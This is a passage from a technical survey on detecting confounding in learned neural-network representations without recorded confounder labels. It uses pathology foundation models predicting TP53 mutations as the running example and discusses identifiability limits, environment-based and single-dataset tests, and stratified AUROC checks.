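# Detecting Confounding in Learned Representations Without Confounder Labels

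## What it means for a learned representation to encode a confounder

A learned representation is the set of numbers that a trained model computes for an input. It encodes a confounder when it predicts an outcome because it carries information about a third variable that is correlated with the outcome. A network that looks for disease in chest X-rays may owe part of its accuracy to signs of the patient's age, and one that examines tumour slides may rely partly on signs of which hospital prepared them. Testing on the same kind of data doesn't reveal the problem, because the third variable helps there just as it did in training. Checking for the variable is fairly routine if it was recorded for every example, but much harder if nobody recorded it or knows what it is. Researchers in pathology, radiology and language modelling have tried several ways to detect confounding without those records.

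### A probe on tumour slides

Pathologists diagnose most cancers by looking at thin slices of tissue, which a laboratory preserves, stains and scans. A pathology foundation model is a large neural network trained on many such scans. For each new slide, it computes a vector of numbers called the slide's *representation* (also called its embedding or activations). Researchers usually freeze the network and train a *probe* on its representations. The probe is a small classifier, most often linear, that takes a representation h and computes a score w·h + b for some label of interest.

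Steiner, Arango-Argoty and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Multimodal Predictions Biologically Supported?*, trained probes of this kind to predict whether a tumour carries a mutation in TP53, a gene that normally restrains cell division. They used data from The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a public collection of slides and genetic measurements from many hospitals. They scored the probes by *AUROC*, the probability that a randomly chosen tumour with the mutation scores higher than a randomly chosen one without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

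Some kinds of cancer carry TP53 mutations far more often than others. Steiner and colleagues calculate that cancer type explains 34% of the variance in TP53 status in this collection. For comparison, suppose there are only two cancer types, equally common, and 80% of tumours of one type have the mutation against 20% of the other. Cancer type then explains 36% of the variance. A probe that used only the cancer type from the slide would rank 64% of the mutated–unmutated pairs correctly, tie on 32% and get 4% wrong. Counting ties as half, its AUROC is 0.80. Many people would consider that respectable for a mutation detector, but the probe could not tell mutated from unmutated tumours within a single cancer type.

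The hospital is another possible confounder. Different institutions contributed different cancer types to TCGA, so a slide's origin and its cancer type are hard to separate. Restricting the data to one cancer type does not fully solve this. Howard, Dolezal and colleagues (2021), in *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy*, found that even among breast cancers, TP53 status varies significantly between contributing hospitals.

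### Confounders, proxies, mediators and real differences

A *confounder* is a variable that makes input and outcome correlate, either because it influences both or because data collection has linked it to both. Cancer type is the first kind. Colon and lung tumours look different and have different mutation rates, so the causal arrows run image ← cancer type → mutation. The hospital is the second kind. It correlates with TP53 mutations because of whose tissue each hospital happened to send, not because hospitals cause mutations. *Causality-aware counterfactual confounding adjustment for feature representations learned by deep models* (Chaibub Neto, 2020) gives a clearer example, a photo collection with cows from French farms and camels from Middle Eastern deserts. Green backgrounds predict cows in that collection, but they would predict cows much less well in one from semi-arid Africa, where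 the grass is brown for much of the year.

*Identifying confounders in deep-learning-based model predictions using DeepRepViz* (Rane, Kim and colleagues, 2023) adds the condition that the variable counts as a confounder only if relying on it stops the model from generalising to its intended application. The paper cites a network that predicted Alzheimer's disease from brain scans. Most patients in its data had been scanned at 3 tesla and most healthy controls at 1.5 tesla, and the network used the scanner's field strength as a stand-in for the disease. Under this condition, field strength is clearly a confounder for clinical use, but whether other variables are confounders depends on what the user wants the prediction for.

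A *proxy* is a feature that predicts the outcome only because it correlates with something else. Stain colour can be a proxy for mutation status when both vary by hospital. Proxies can also be biological. The University of Warwick's *AI cancer tools risk “shortcut learning” rather than detecting true biology* gives the example of BRAF, a cancer gene whose mutations often occur together with microsatellite instability, a sign of faulty DNA repair. A model can learn to recognise the instability and report a BRAF mutation, which is correct only where the two coincide. The underlying study, *Confounding factors and biases abound when predicting molecular biomarkers from histological images* (Dawood, Branson and colleagues, 2026), found strong dependencies of this sort across several cancers and datasets. *Spurious signal* is predictive information that comes from a confounder or a proxy and may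 fail when conditions change.

A *mediator* lies on the causal path between what one wants to predict and what one observes. If a TP53 mutation makes cell nuclei irregular, and that irregularity is visible in the slide, then a probe that relies on irregular nuclei is working as intended. Correlations alone cannot distinguish mediation from confounding, since in both cases the variable is visible in the image and correlates with the outcome. Tumour grade, the pathologist's rating of how abnormal the tissue looks, could plausibly be either a mediator or a confounder. Grade is still a useful baseline. According to the University of Warwick, deep-learning systems predicted certain biomarkers with just over 80% accuracy, while grade alone gave about 75%.

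A representation can also encode *real differences between groups*. TP53 mutations are more common in some cancers than in others, so a predictor that uses this fact relies on a pattern that holds in the population. *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* (Brown, Tomasev and colleagues, 2023) makes the same point about sex and skin colour, which affect the risk of breast cancer and melanoma; a model that ignores them may perform worse. But a doctor knows the organ before anyone scans a slide. *Generalizable biomarker prediction from cancer pathology slides with self-supervised deep learning* reports that a trivial model given only age, gender, organ and the side of the bowel predicted mutations in two genes in colorectal cancer about as well as the slide model did. Cancer type is legitimate information for estimating a rough mutation rate by patient group,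 but it is a confounder when the slide model is meant to replace a genetic test.

### Decodable, used, liable to fail

People who say that a model "encodes the hospital" may mean any of three things, each of which needs separate evidence: that one can decode the hospital from the representation, that a predictor built on the representation uses information about the hospital, or that the predictions will fail when the mix of hospitals changes.

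To show that a variable is decodable, one trains a probe for it and tests the probe on held-out examples. For hospitals the answer is hardly in doubt. de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, took 2,000 small image patches from five tissue types and five medical centres and ran them through ten foundation models. From the representations of one model, Phikon-v2, a linear classifier named the centre with 99.3% accuracy and the tissue type with 83%. They also looked at each patch's 50 nearest neighbours in the representation and computed a robustness index:

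R = (neighbours of the same tissue type) / (neighbours from the same centre),

with both counts summed over all patches. Phikon-v2 scored 0.74. Only one model of the ten, Virchow2, got above 1, at 1.2.

Later work still finds that models encode the hospital. In June 2026, the Berlin research institute BIFOLD announced PathoROB, a benchmark covering 34 medical centres and 20 foundation models. Its researchers could recover the hospital with 88–98% accuracy, and every model had some weakness, though larger models trained on more varied data did best. *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) also describes centre signatures as persisting in current models. Most of the signature seems to be technical. Networks that Howard and colleagues trained to identify the hospital from the slide reached AUROCs of 0.964 to 0.998, depending on the cancer, whereas a network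 given only the patients' clinical characteristics averaged 0.623.

Being able to decode a confounder from a representation does not show that a model uses it. A linear probe for TP53 can put no weight on the directions that encode the hospital, even when another probe can easily identify the hospital. The best evidence comes from Brown and colleagues, who trained networks to find fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays. They built one training set in which patients with and without fluid had similar ages, and another in which the two groups differed by about eleven years. They then compared networks that allowed age to be decoded equally well, with an average error of 8.5 to 9.5 years. Performance differed by 1.6% per decade of patient age in networks trained on the balanced set and by 47% per decade in networks trained on the skewed set.

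Showing that a network uses information in its representation requires changing that information and checking whether the predictions change. Brown and colleagues gave each network a second task, predicting age, and strengthened, weakened or reversed the training signal from that task. This produced 125 networks that encoded different amounts of age information. On the skewed data, networks with more age information were less fair across ages (absolute rank correlation 0.67), but on the balanced data there was no significant relation. The experiment tests whether age information drives unequal performance, which is a narrower question than whether the network uses age at all.

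Tracing errors takes less work and also provides evidence. de Jong and colleagues looked at patches that a nearest-neighbour classifier had assigned to the wrong tissue type and checked which centres the misleading neighbours came from. If centre had no effect, about a fifth of these neighbours should come from the same centre as the patch, because there were five centres. For Phikon-v2, the closest misleading neighbours came from the same centre more than 95% of the time. This is strong evidence that centre affects this classifier, but nearest-neighbour methods depend on whatever dominates distance in the representation, and a trained linear probe might do better.

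A predictor can rely on a confounder without failing as long as the confounder's relation to the outcome stays the same. Failure therefore depends on the new data as well as the predictor, and testing for it requires data in which that relation has changed. Chaibub Neto showed this with handwritten digits that he coloured red or green, mostly according to their labels. Colour improved the predictions when the test digits were coloured the same way, but the predictions got steadily worse as he weakened the link between colour and label.

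On real slides, Howard and colleagues compared ordinary cross-validation with a version in which no hospital contributes to both training and test data. Of 56 features that networks could predict under the ordinary scheme, 51 became harder to predict and 20 were no longer detectable. The AUROC for RNF43 mutations in colorectal cancer fell from 0.688 to 0.494. The AUROC for TP53 mutations in breast cancer barely changed, even though their frequency varies by hospital and the hospital can be identified almost perfectly from the slides. This result does not rule out confounding in a probe trained across many cancers, because such a probe could rely on cancer type, which does not vary within breast cancer. Howard and colleagues also note that the test may erase a true biological association if it is present at only one site.

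### When someone recorded the confounder

When each example has a recorded value of the confounder (a *confounder label*), detecting confounding mostly consists of fitting a second model. Rane and colleagues describe an older method that tests each candidate variable separately. If the input predicts the variable and the variable predicts the outcome, the variable is a potential confounder. This method does not examine the trained network itself.

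For that, Rane, Kim and colleagues, in *DeepRepViz*, propose the Con-score. They take the network's last layer before the output and fit a linear model that predicts the candidate variable c from it. The score is

Con(c) = R² · |cos θ|.

R² measures how well the linear model predicts c, from 0 to 1, and θ is the angle between that model's weights and the weights the network uses to predict the outcome. The score is high only if c is easy to decode and the two sets of weights point in nearly the same direction. In one experiment, a network was trained on 12,000 brain scans from the UK Biobank, a large health study, to tell chronic alcohol users from non-users, and eight variables were scored. Sex scored highest, at 0.35, and most of the people the network classed as heavy drinkers were men. The network predicted alcohol use poorly, with a pseudo-R² of 2.6%, so sex may have accounted for much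 of its limited predictive power.

The Con-score measures whether a variable can be decoded from a representation and gives some indication that the network uses it, but it involves no intervention. Because sex and drinking correlate in the data, sex would still score above zero in a network that had learned only a true effect of alcohol on the brain, since the linear model for sex could exploit that effect. The score also does not distinguish a confounder from a mediator. Rane and colleagues acknowledge this and call a high score necessary but not sufficient for confounding. In a network that predicted sex, total brain volume scored 0.18, and they say that whether it is a confounder or an explanation depends on the research question.

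*SHORTKIT-ML* (Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues, 2026) collects more than 20 detection methods for medical-image representations in one software package. It defines a shortcut as any dependence between representation and attribute that remains once the label is fixed. By that definition, cancer type would be a shortcut in the TP53 case if one could decode it among the mutated tumours alone, even if the TP53 probe did not use it. The definition is therefore about decodability. Confounder labels make detection tractable, but the methods often disagree even with them, and three reported a shortcut in every artificial dataset that contained none.

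Confounder labels also make it possible to correct the representation. Chaibub Neto regresses each number in the representation on the outcome and the confounder, then subtracts the confounder's estimated contribution. This also requires the confounder's value for every new example, which a hospital may not be able to supply.

### Three meanings of "without labels"

Researchers use "without confounder labels" to describe very different situations, and a method that works in one may be useless in another.

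Sometimes nobody has a candidate confounder, so researchers can't train a second probe to detect it or edit an image to change it. Howard and colleagues mention another group's finding that JPEG compression quality strongly confounds classification in TCGA. A team worried only about stain colour would have had no reason to check compression.

In other cases, people suspect a confounder but have no record of it. Cajas and colleagues cite X-ray models that detect a collapsed lung by the chest drain that doctors insert to treat it. A radiologist could easily identify the drain as a possible confounder, but the dataset may not record which patients have one. Researchers can then label a few hundred images by hand, or alter images to add or remove the drain, but both methods depend on the suspicion being right.

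Finally, researchers may have a record of the confounder and deliberately withhold it from the test. Steiner and colleagues did this with DECAT, a procedure that looks for spurious signal by comparing groups of patients. TCGA lists every patient's cancer type, which they withheld from DECAT and then used to check whether the AUROC drops when only tumours of the same type are compared. This is a sensible way to test a detector because the answer is available, but it is a fairly easy test. The variables people record tend to be the large and obvious ones, and cancer type, which accounts for 34% of the variance in TP53 status, is a very large one. A detector that catches it may still miss a faint scanner artefact that nobody has thought of, and there would be no recorded variable to check that result against.

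## Why data alone cannot reveal a confounder, and which assumptions make a test possible

Suppose a researcher has only a representation and a label for each of a million slides. Collecting another million will not show which part of the representation encodes the disease and which part encodes the hospital, because a second account of how the data arose, with the two parts' roles swapped, always fits equally well. A test for an unrecorded confounder therefore needs either an assumption about how the data arose or an extra measurement.

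### Two worlds with the same data

Chen, Bian and colleagues (2023), in *Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?*, give a small example. They build artificial graphs, which are networks of nodes and links like the diagram of a molecule, by joining two pieces. Each graph has a label, +1 or −1 with equal probability. The causal piece disagrees with the label 20% of the time everywhere. The spurious piece disagrees 10% of the time in one environment and 30% in another. An *environment* is a part of the data in which the spurious signal relates to the outcome with its own strength, such as the slides from one hospital. The two pieces err independently once the label is fixed, which gives these shares:

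| | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Pooled equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pieces agree with the label | 72% | 56% | 64% |
| Only the causal piece agrees | 8% | 24% | 16% |
| Only the spurious piece agrees | 18% | 14% | 16% |
| Neither agrees | 2% | 6% | 4% |

The problem is easy with the first two columns, because the causal piece is right 80% of the time in both, while the spurious piece is right 90% of the time in the first and 70% in the second. In the pooled column both pieces are right 80% of the time, and swapping their names leaves the data unchanged. In a second world, the piece called spurious could be the stable one, and the other could be right 90% and then 70% of the time. The pooled data would be the same. An algorithm that receives only pooled data must give the same answer in both worlds, so it is wrong in one of them.

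The two features don't have to be equally accurate. *ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022) uses two binary features that agree with the label 75% and 85% of the time in the pooled data. The first could be stable at 75% while the second varies between 80% and 90%, or the second could be stable at 85% while the first varies between 70% and 80%.

Their Theorem 1 extends this to any pooled distribution P(X, Y) in which spurious features are present. Let X_v be the stable features, which they take to be the direct causes of the label Y, and let X_s be the spurious ones. There is always another pair, X′_v and X′_s, that generates exactly the same distribution, but in which the supposedly stable X′_v includes spurious features.

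The proof constructs the second process. In the simplest case, with a single stable feature, it goes as follows. Draw X_s from its own distribution and declare it the stable feature. Draw a random number η₁ between 0 and 1, and let Y be the corresponding quantile of the label's distribution given X_s; if 70% of examples with this X_s have label 1, then 70% of the possible values of η₁ produce a 1. Finally, use a second random number η₂ to draw X_v from its distribution given Y and X_s. Multiplying the three steps gives

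P(X_s) · P(Y | X_s) · P(X_v | Y, X_s) = P(X_v, X_s, Y),

which is the distribution of the original data. With several stable features, Lin and colleagues demote just one and promote the spurious features in its place. The new process can have environments too. If one splits the examples by whether η₂ is above or below one half, the label depends on X_s in the same way in both halves, while the demoted feature generally relates to it differently.

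Lin and colleagues also tried the example on images. They coloured handwritten digits so that shape matched the label 75% of the time and colour matched it 85% of the time. Shape was the stable feature in the first dataset and colour in the second, and the spurious feature matched the label only 10% of the time at test. Ordinary training reached 14.5% test accuracy on the first dataset and 80.1% on the second. EIIL, a method that infers environments from a first model's errors, reached 67.2% and 17.8%, because it relied on shape in both. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which looks for features that support the same best classifier in every environment, reached 66.4% and 84.7%, but it used the true environments.

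Someone who looks at the digits may judge shape to be the right feature because they know how people usually label digits, but the pooled data do not contain that knowledge. Computing a representation does not add it, because a representation is a function of the input. If two worlds have the same joint distribution of inputs and labels, they also have the same joint distribution of representations and labels.

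### Pearl's argument

Judea Pearl, whose book *Causality* (2009) is a standard reference on causal inference, argues that there is no statistical test for confounding, because confounding is not a property of the distribution of the observed data. A treatment T and an outcome Y are unconfounded if

P(Y | T = t) = P(Y | do(T = t)),

where do(T = t) means that someone sets T to t instead of merely observing that value. Records are enough to estimate the left side, but they do not determine the right side.

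Suppose a binary treatment and a binary outcome agree in 80% of cases, with each value equally common. If the treatment causes the outcome, giving it to everyone produces the outcome in 80% of people. But a hidden coin flip might instead decide who gets the treatment, with the outcome matching the coin 80% of the time. Giving everyone the treatment would then leave the outcome at 50%. The recorded data are identical in both cases. In *Detecting Hidden Confounding In Observational Data Using Multiple Environments*, Karlsson and Krijthe (2022) call the absence of hidden confounding an untestable assumption when there is only one dataset.

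Lin and colleagues ask which features keep a stable relation to the label, while Pearl asks whether an association equals a causal effect. A feature can be stable without causing anything, so the difference between these questions matters when the features come from a neural network. Pooled data alone is not enough to answer either one.

### What it takes to break the tie

One remedy is to record another variable Z with each example, such as the time or place. Lin and colleagues use Z to divide the data into environments, then look for features whose relation to the label is the same in all of them. They prove that this works, under some technical assumptions, if two conditions hold. First, once the stable features are known, no division based on Z may add information about the label. Second, for every spurious feature, there must be some division based on Z in which the feature's relation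 to the label differs between environments. The first condition excludes any Z that determines the label, and any arbitrary assignment of individual examples to environments. The theorem therefore still applies when environments are guessed from the inputs and labels.

In an experiment with celebrity photos, the task was to predict smiling, which the researchers had made correlate with gender. With one auxiliary annotation, such as whether the person looks young, accuracy in the worst test environment was 47.6%, the same as with ordinary training. With seven it was 67.3%, compared with 75.0% for IRM with environments based on gender. Results also depend on the choice of Z. When the task was to recognise land cover in African satellite data after training on other continents, location worked better as Z than climate did (66.1% against 62.5%). Lin and colleagues explain that climate helps to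 predict land cover, which violates the first condition. Without further assumptions, no one can verify either condition from the data.

Chen and colleagues try to do without Z by assuming that the same piece, causal or spurious, is more closely tied to the label in every environment. This rules out their own example, where the spurious piece is stronger in the first environment and weaker in the second. They say the assumption also resolves Lin and colleagues' counterexample, but both processes in that counterexample already satisfy it, with the spurious feature always stronger in one and the stable feature always stronger in the other. The assumption therefore can't distinguish the two processes unless one also knows which feature is stronger, the spurious or the stable one. In Chen and colleagues' method, much of that knowledge comes from an assistant model, which must tend to follow the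 spurious piece.

Even perfect environment labels cannot expose a spurious signal that relates to the target label in the same way in every environment. The extreme case is a signal that always coincides with the target label, as happens with some probes for truth in language models.

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, work out how much difference is enough in a linear model. The input has d dimensions, of which k are stable and d − k are spurious. The label is a linear function of the stable part plus Gaussian noise, and the stable part has the same distribution everywhere. In environment e, the spurious part is

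X_s = μ_e · Y + noise,

so the vector μ_e describes how strongly, and in which direction, the spurious part follows the label there. Zhou and colleagues collect the differences between environments in a matrix

F = Σ (μ_e − μ_e′)(μ_e − μ_e′)ᵀ,

with the sum taken over all pairs. If F has rank d − k, meaning that the differences cover every spurious direction, then the stable part is the only k-dimensional subspace whose relation to the label is the same in all environments. Exceptions occur only for special parameter values at which effects cancel exactly.

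The rank matters because if all the μ_e agree along some spurious direction, the input along that direction predicts the label equally well in every environment, just as a stable feature would. Full rank means there is no such direction. But m environments yield at most m − 1 independent differences, so the condition requires at least d − k + 1 environments. The five medical centres in de Jong and colleagues' study would cover at most four spurious directions, and the 34 centres in BIFOLD's benchmark at most 33. A representation of a thousand numbers could have many more. Full rank is sufficient but not necessary, and fewer environments may be enough if the spurious variation has a simpler structure. If all the μ_e are identical, however, no amount of data can identify the stable part.

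Weak differences between environments also greatly increase the amount of data needed. When the differences are spread over all spurious directions, the number of examples needed per environment is proportional to k(d − k)/(mγ²), where γ measures how far the environments differ. Halving γ therefore quadruples the number of examples. Computation may also be an obstacle. On artificial data, the best fast method needed up to 27 times as many examples as exhaustive search. Zhou and colleagues prove that no fast method can solve some instances if a certain sparse-recovery problem is hard.

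They also propose a diagnostic for learned features. They compute each coordinate's correlation with the label in each environment, take the range across environments, and then take the median over coordinates. On Waterbirds, a set of bird photos whose backgrounds tend to match the type of bird, this median rose from 0.22 to 0.42 when they removed the background bias, and accuracy on the worst group rose from 74% to 86%. The comparison is weak evidence for the diagnostic, since removing the bias would make the task easier anyway. The diagnostic also requires environment labels.

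### Two tests for a single dataset

Two methods try to detect confounding without any environments. Each assumes that an unconfounded relation has a recognisable form.

Janzing and Schölkopf (2017), in *Detecting Confounding in Multivariate Linear Models via Spectral Analysis*, start from d possible causes X, an outcome Y, and a single hidden confounder U with variance 1:

X = bU + E,
Y = a·X + cU + F.

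E and F are noise, a is the causal effect, and b and c describe the confounder's influence on X and Y. Ordinary regression of Y on X returns the coefficients

â = a + c Σ⁻¹b,

where Σ is the covariance matrix of X. The second term is the error due to confounding. Janzing and Schölkopf define the strength of confounding as

β = ‖cΣ⁻¹b‖² / (‖a‖² + ‖cΣ⁻¹b‖²),

which runs from 0 to 1. Regression does not separate the two terms. If the data are Gaussian, a model with causal effect â and no confounder always fits perfectly.

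Their additional assumption is *generic orientation*. If a is determined independently of Σ, then in high dimensions its squared length should be spread about evenly over the eigenvectors of Σ, which are the principal directions in which X varies. The confounding term need not follow this pattern, because it contains Σ⁻¹. Suppose, for illustration, that Σ has eigenvalues 4, 2 and 1. An unconfounded â would have about a third of its squared length in each direction. If the relation is purely confounded, and the confounder is weak enough to leave Σ almost unchanged, the shares are proportional to one over the squared eigenvalue, or roughly 5%, 19% and 76%. If the noise E instead varies equally in all directions, a purely confounded â has all its squared length in the direction with the largest eigenvalue.

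The algorithm computes Σ and â, splits â along the eigenvectors of Σ, and records the squared share in each direction. It then computes the shares expected for each combination of β and a second parameter, which describes how much of X the confounder explains. After smoothing both sets of shares, it chooses the combination that fits best and returns its β.

On simulated data that met all the assumptions, the estimates improved with more dimensions, but only if there were enough examples. Janzing and Schölkopf advise against using fewer than 1,000 examples unless there are about ten dimensions or fewer. They also built a physical test in which X was a webcam image of 3 × 3 pixels and Y was the reading of a light sensor in front of a screen showing that image. The confounder was a pair of LEDs with randomly varying brightness. The method returned 0 in an unconfounded version of the set-up.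 In a purely confounded version, where the correct value was 0.998, it returned 0.68. Janzing and Schölkopf think the assumption of generic orientation was the problem, because neighbouring pixels brighten together and every pixel raises the sensor reading. They expect the same underestimation in many other applications.

The results on observational data are mixed. For ratings of red wine with 11 measured ingredients, the estimate was 0. It rose to 0.55 when Janzing and Schölkopf left out alcohol, the strongest predictor, and stayed at 0 when they left out any other ingredient. The estimate was also 0 for crime in 77 areas of Chicago, even though the regression linked a lack of high-school diplomas to less crime, a link they attribute to a probable confounder. Their smallest simulated datasets had 100 examples, more than the 77 areas here.

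*Detecting Unobserved Confounders* (Chen, Mao and colleagues, 2026) drops the requirement that relations be linear. Its method, Kernel Regression Confounder Detection (KRCD), combines the treatment and the recorded covariates into one input Z. Without hidden confounding, the outcome is Y = g(Z) + noise. A hidden confounder U adds a term h(U) to the outcome and also influences the treatment. KRCD approximates g by a weighted sum of P fixed functions of Z and estimates the weights twice. The first fit minimises the ordinary squared error. The second multiplies each example's squared error by ‖Z‖², so that examples far from the origin count for more.

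If g is a weighted sum of the P functions and the noise is independent of Z, both fits approach the same weights. If a confounder adds a component that the P functions cannot represent, the fits approach different weights. KRCD divides the difference in each weight by its standard error and reports confounding if any difference is significant at the 5% level after correcting for P tests.

Chen and colleagues tested KRCD on birth records of twins, with simulated treatments and outcomes. With 1,000 records and no confounding, it raised no false alarms. At a confounding strength of 0.25 it did no better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.51, but at 0.5 the AUROC was 0.98. In a second experiment, a polynomial kernel detected even weak confounding, while a Gaussian kernel detected only stronger confounding.

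KRCD, however, measures whether the chosen functions fit. The average outcome for a given input is g(Z) + E[h(U) | Z], and the second term is also a function of Z. If the P functions are flexible enough to represent the sum, the two fits agree and the confounder goes undetected. If they are too rigid to represent g, the fits can differ even without a confounder. In these simulations g was a quadratic, which a polynomial kernel can match, so the absence of false alarms is only weak evidence that the test would avoid them on data where the form of g is unknown.

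### Tests that compare environments

When several environments are available, one can look for signs that something hidden changes between them. Karlsson and Krijthe consider a treatment T, an outcome Y and known common causes X, recorded in several hospitals. They assume that the same causal graph holds everywhere but that its mechanisms vary: how doctors assign treatment, how patients respond, and who comes to the hospital. Each of these must vary independently of the others. The outcome must not influence the treatment, and variables must be independent only where the graph implies it. There is then hidden confounding if and only if, for two patients i and j in the same hospital,

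T_j depends on Y_i, given T_i, X_i and X_j.

Suppose doctors give a drug more often to severely ill patients, but nobody records severity. Then one patient's treatment helps predict the outcome of another patient at the same hospital. If patients i and j both received the drug, the hospital may prescribe it freely, or it may receive many severe cases. If it receives many severe cases, patient i is more likely to be severely ill and do badly. If severity played no part in prescribing, patient j's treatment would be evidence only of the hospital's prescribing habits, which don't help predict patient i's outcome once we know patient i's own treatment.

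In simulations and on a partly simulated dataset of twins, the procedure was right in most cases, especially when the confounding bias was large. It depends heavily on variation between environments, and it failed completely in the KRCD experiments where all environments shared the same mechanisms. Dependence between mechanisms can also cause errors. If hospitals that prescribe freely also provide better aftercare, patient j's treatment predicts patient i's outcome even without a hidden patient trait.

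*Detecting and Measuring Confounding Using Causal Mechanism Shifts* (Reddy and Balasubramanian, 2024) builds on an information-theoretic method for finding confounders through changes in mechanisms (Mameche, Vreeken and Kaltenpoth, 2024) and adopts two of its assumptions. *Shift faithfulness* means that a change in a hidden confounder's mechanism shows up as a change in every variable it influences. *Confounder minimality* limits the number of hidden confounders, so that one cause shared by many variables is a better explanation than a separate cause for each pair. Reddy and Balasubramanian also assume that mechanisms change rarely, so if two variables' mechanisms change in the same environments, a common cause is more plausible than coincidence.

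They propose three measures. CNF-1 compares what one observes with what happens under intervention, in both directions. If X_i causes X_j without confounding, observing X_i predicts X_j exactly as well as setting X_i would, so one of the two discrepancies is zero. With a confounder, both are positive, and CNF-1 is

1 − exp(−smaller discrepancy).

This requires environments in which someone has set each variable, so it relies on experiments and not only on observation.

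CNF-2 needs no such experiments. It averages each variable within every environment where both mechanisms have changed, then computes 1 − exp(−I), where I is the mutual information between the two series of averages. If a hidden variable's mean changes from one environment to the next, it moves both averages together. When the causal direction is known, CNF-3 replaces one of the averages with the effect's average given the cause.

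On simulated networks of 10 to 25 binary variables, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, ranged from 0.68 to 0.91 across the three measures. With at least 200 examples per environment, CNF-1 found every confounded pair, but 17% to 36% of the pairs it flagged were not confounded. The three measures can give different results for the same pair. Reddy and Balasubramanian leave the search for suitable real datasets to future work.

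Asking experts about treatment decisions can also reveal a confounder. *Confounder Detection via Treatment Intent* (Plečko, Okanović and colleagues, 2026) matches patients who look alike in the records but received different treatments, then asks an expert who makes such decisions to explain why the treatments differed. The answers can include variables that nobody recorded. The paper also reports strong evidence of hidden confounding in health records from intensive care. The method works because a doctor had reasons for choosing each treatment. It has no direct counterpart for TP53 mutations, because no one chose which tumours would carry them.

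### When the "causes" are coordinates of a representation

These tests were designed for variables that could act on an outcome, such as drugs or ingredients. The coordinates of a representation come at the end of the causal chain. A TP53 mutation changes the tissue, the tissue appears on the slide, and the network turns the slide into a vector. Changing the vector has no effect on the mutation, whatever the network has learned, so there is no causal effect to test for confounding.

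The spectral method would give a misleading answer here. Janzing and Schölkopf exclude cases in which Y causes X, because the data would look the same if the hidden confounder were an exact copy of Y. A representation that faithfully recorded the effects of a mutation could therefore be classified as completely confounded.

The reversed direction also undermines methods that look for stable features. Suppose 80% of mutated tumours and 20% of unmutated ones have irregular nuclei in every hospital. A tumour with irregular nuclei then has an 80% chance of being mutated in a hospital where half the tumours are mutated, but a 50% chance where a fifth are. The biology is the same in both hospitals, but the feature's relation to the label differs, so a method that requires P(Y | X) to be stable would reject the feature. The hospital would also fail Lin and colleagues' first condition, because it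 adds information about the mutation even when the nuclei are known. Reweighting the hospitals to the same mutation rate would fix the problem in this example. In real data, however, the mutation rate often varies because the mix of cancer types varies, and reweighting by mutation alone leaves that mix unequal.

A causal reading is easier to defend when people assign the label by looking at the input. If someone calls a photo a cow because of the animal's shape, the shape caused the label. But each coordinate of a representation usually mixes many visual properties, and the choice of axes is arbitrary. Multiplying every vector by an invertible matrix leaves a linear probe's predictions unchanged if its weights are adjusted to match, but it changes the covariance matrix and therefore the spectral method's result. One such matrix turns the covariance into the identity, and Janzing and Schölkopf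 note that their method is then pointless. A network trained on the label may also come to vary most along the directions that predict it, which would align the regression coefficients with the leading eigenvectors even without a confounder. With hundreds of dimensions, unregularised regression would also need a very large sample.

KRCD could be run on a representation, but a positive result would be hard to interpret, because it might only mean that the chosen functions fit the relation between vector and label poorly. Reddy and Balasubramanian's measures assume that mechanisms change rarely and separately. This assumption is hard to defend for pairs of coordinates in a representation. All coordinates are functions of the same image, so every pair has a common cause, and a new scanner can shift many of them at once.

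Karlsson and Krijthe's approach looks the most promising because they also prove a version for two variables, without X, that doesn't require knowing whether T influences Y or Y influences T. T could be a probe's score, Y the mutation, and the environment the hospital. Confounding then requires two dependencies: one patient's score must help predict another patient's mutation given the second patient's score, and also given the first patient's own mutation status. If the mutation causes the score and there is no confounding, only the first dependency appears, so a difference in mutation rates between hospitals would not cause a false positive. A hidden mix of cancer types could produce both dependencies.

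This would still require many hospitals, with mutation rates that vary independently of how each hospital prepares its slides. It would also require a record of which hospital each slide came from, so any new confounder it revealed would have to be something other than the hospital. Karlsson and Krijthe tested their procedure on simulated data and the twins dataset, not on the output of a network. Janzing and Schölkopf, Reddy and Balasubramanian, and the KRCD paper do not report a test on a learned representation either. Zhou and colleagues compute their diagnostic on learned features, but it measures whether the environments differ enough for a method to succeed, not whether a particular representation is confounded.

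## Checking a predictor within strata, and how the check can mislead

Confounding tests built for drugs, wine and crime rates have not been shown to work on learned representations, so researchers who suspect a particular variable of confounding usually use *stratification*. They group the test examples by that variable's value and check whether the predictor still works within each group, or stratum. For a TP53 probe, the strata might be cancer types.

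Stratification requires a recorded value of the suspected variable for every test example, so it can confirm a suspicion but can't discover a confounder that nobody has recorded or thought of. Developers of label-free methods still use it to check whether a warning was correct, as Steiner and colleagues did with DECAT.

### The procedure

The analyst trains the predictor, freezes it and uses it to score held-out examples. The analyst then splits those examples by the candidate variable, computes an AUROC in each stratum, and compares their average with the pooled AUROC of the same scores. The predictor has to stay frozen because training a new probe in each stratum would instead test whether the representation contains useful information there. Each new probe would also have fewer examples to learn from.

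AUROC compares positives with negatives, so it is undefined in a stratum whose examples all have the same label. Leaving out such strata can distort a comparison between within-stratum and pooled AUROC. *When Does Exercise-Specific Joint Selection Help?* (2026), an audit of models that judge repetitions of physical exercises, compares AUROC across people with AUROC within each person. Of the 60 combinations of person and exercise, seven had no repetitions and two had only incorrect ones. The audit therefore recomputes the pooled AUROC on the remaining 51, so that the excluded combinations can't account for any difference.

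The average also depends on whether strata are weighted equally, by number of examples, or by number of pairs. *Covariate-adjusted measures of discrimination for survival data* explains that restricting a comparison to pairs with the same value of a covariate weights each value by the square of its frequency. A stratum with twice as many examples as another and the same share of positives has four times as many pairs, so one or two common cancers can dominate a pair-weighted average.

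### Splitting the pairs

Because AUROC counts correctly ranked positive–negative pairs, one can split it according to where the pairs lie. Let stratum k contain P_k positives and N_k negatives, out of P and N in total. Then P_k · N_k of the P · N pairs lie inside stratum k, and the share of pairs that lie inside any single stratum is

w = Σ P_k N_k / (P N).

Every other pair has its positive in one stratum and its negative in another. Adding up the correctly ranked pairs of both kinds gives

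pooled AUROC = w × within-stratum AUROC + (1 − w) × between-stratum AUROC.

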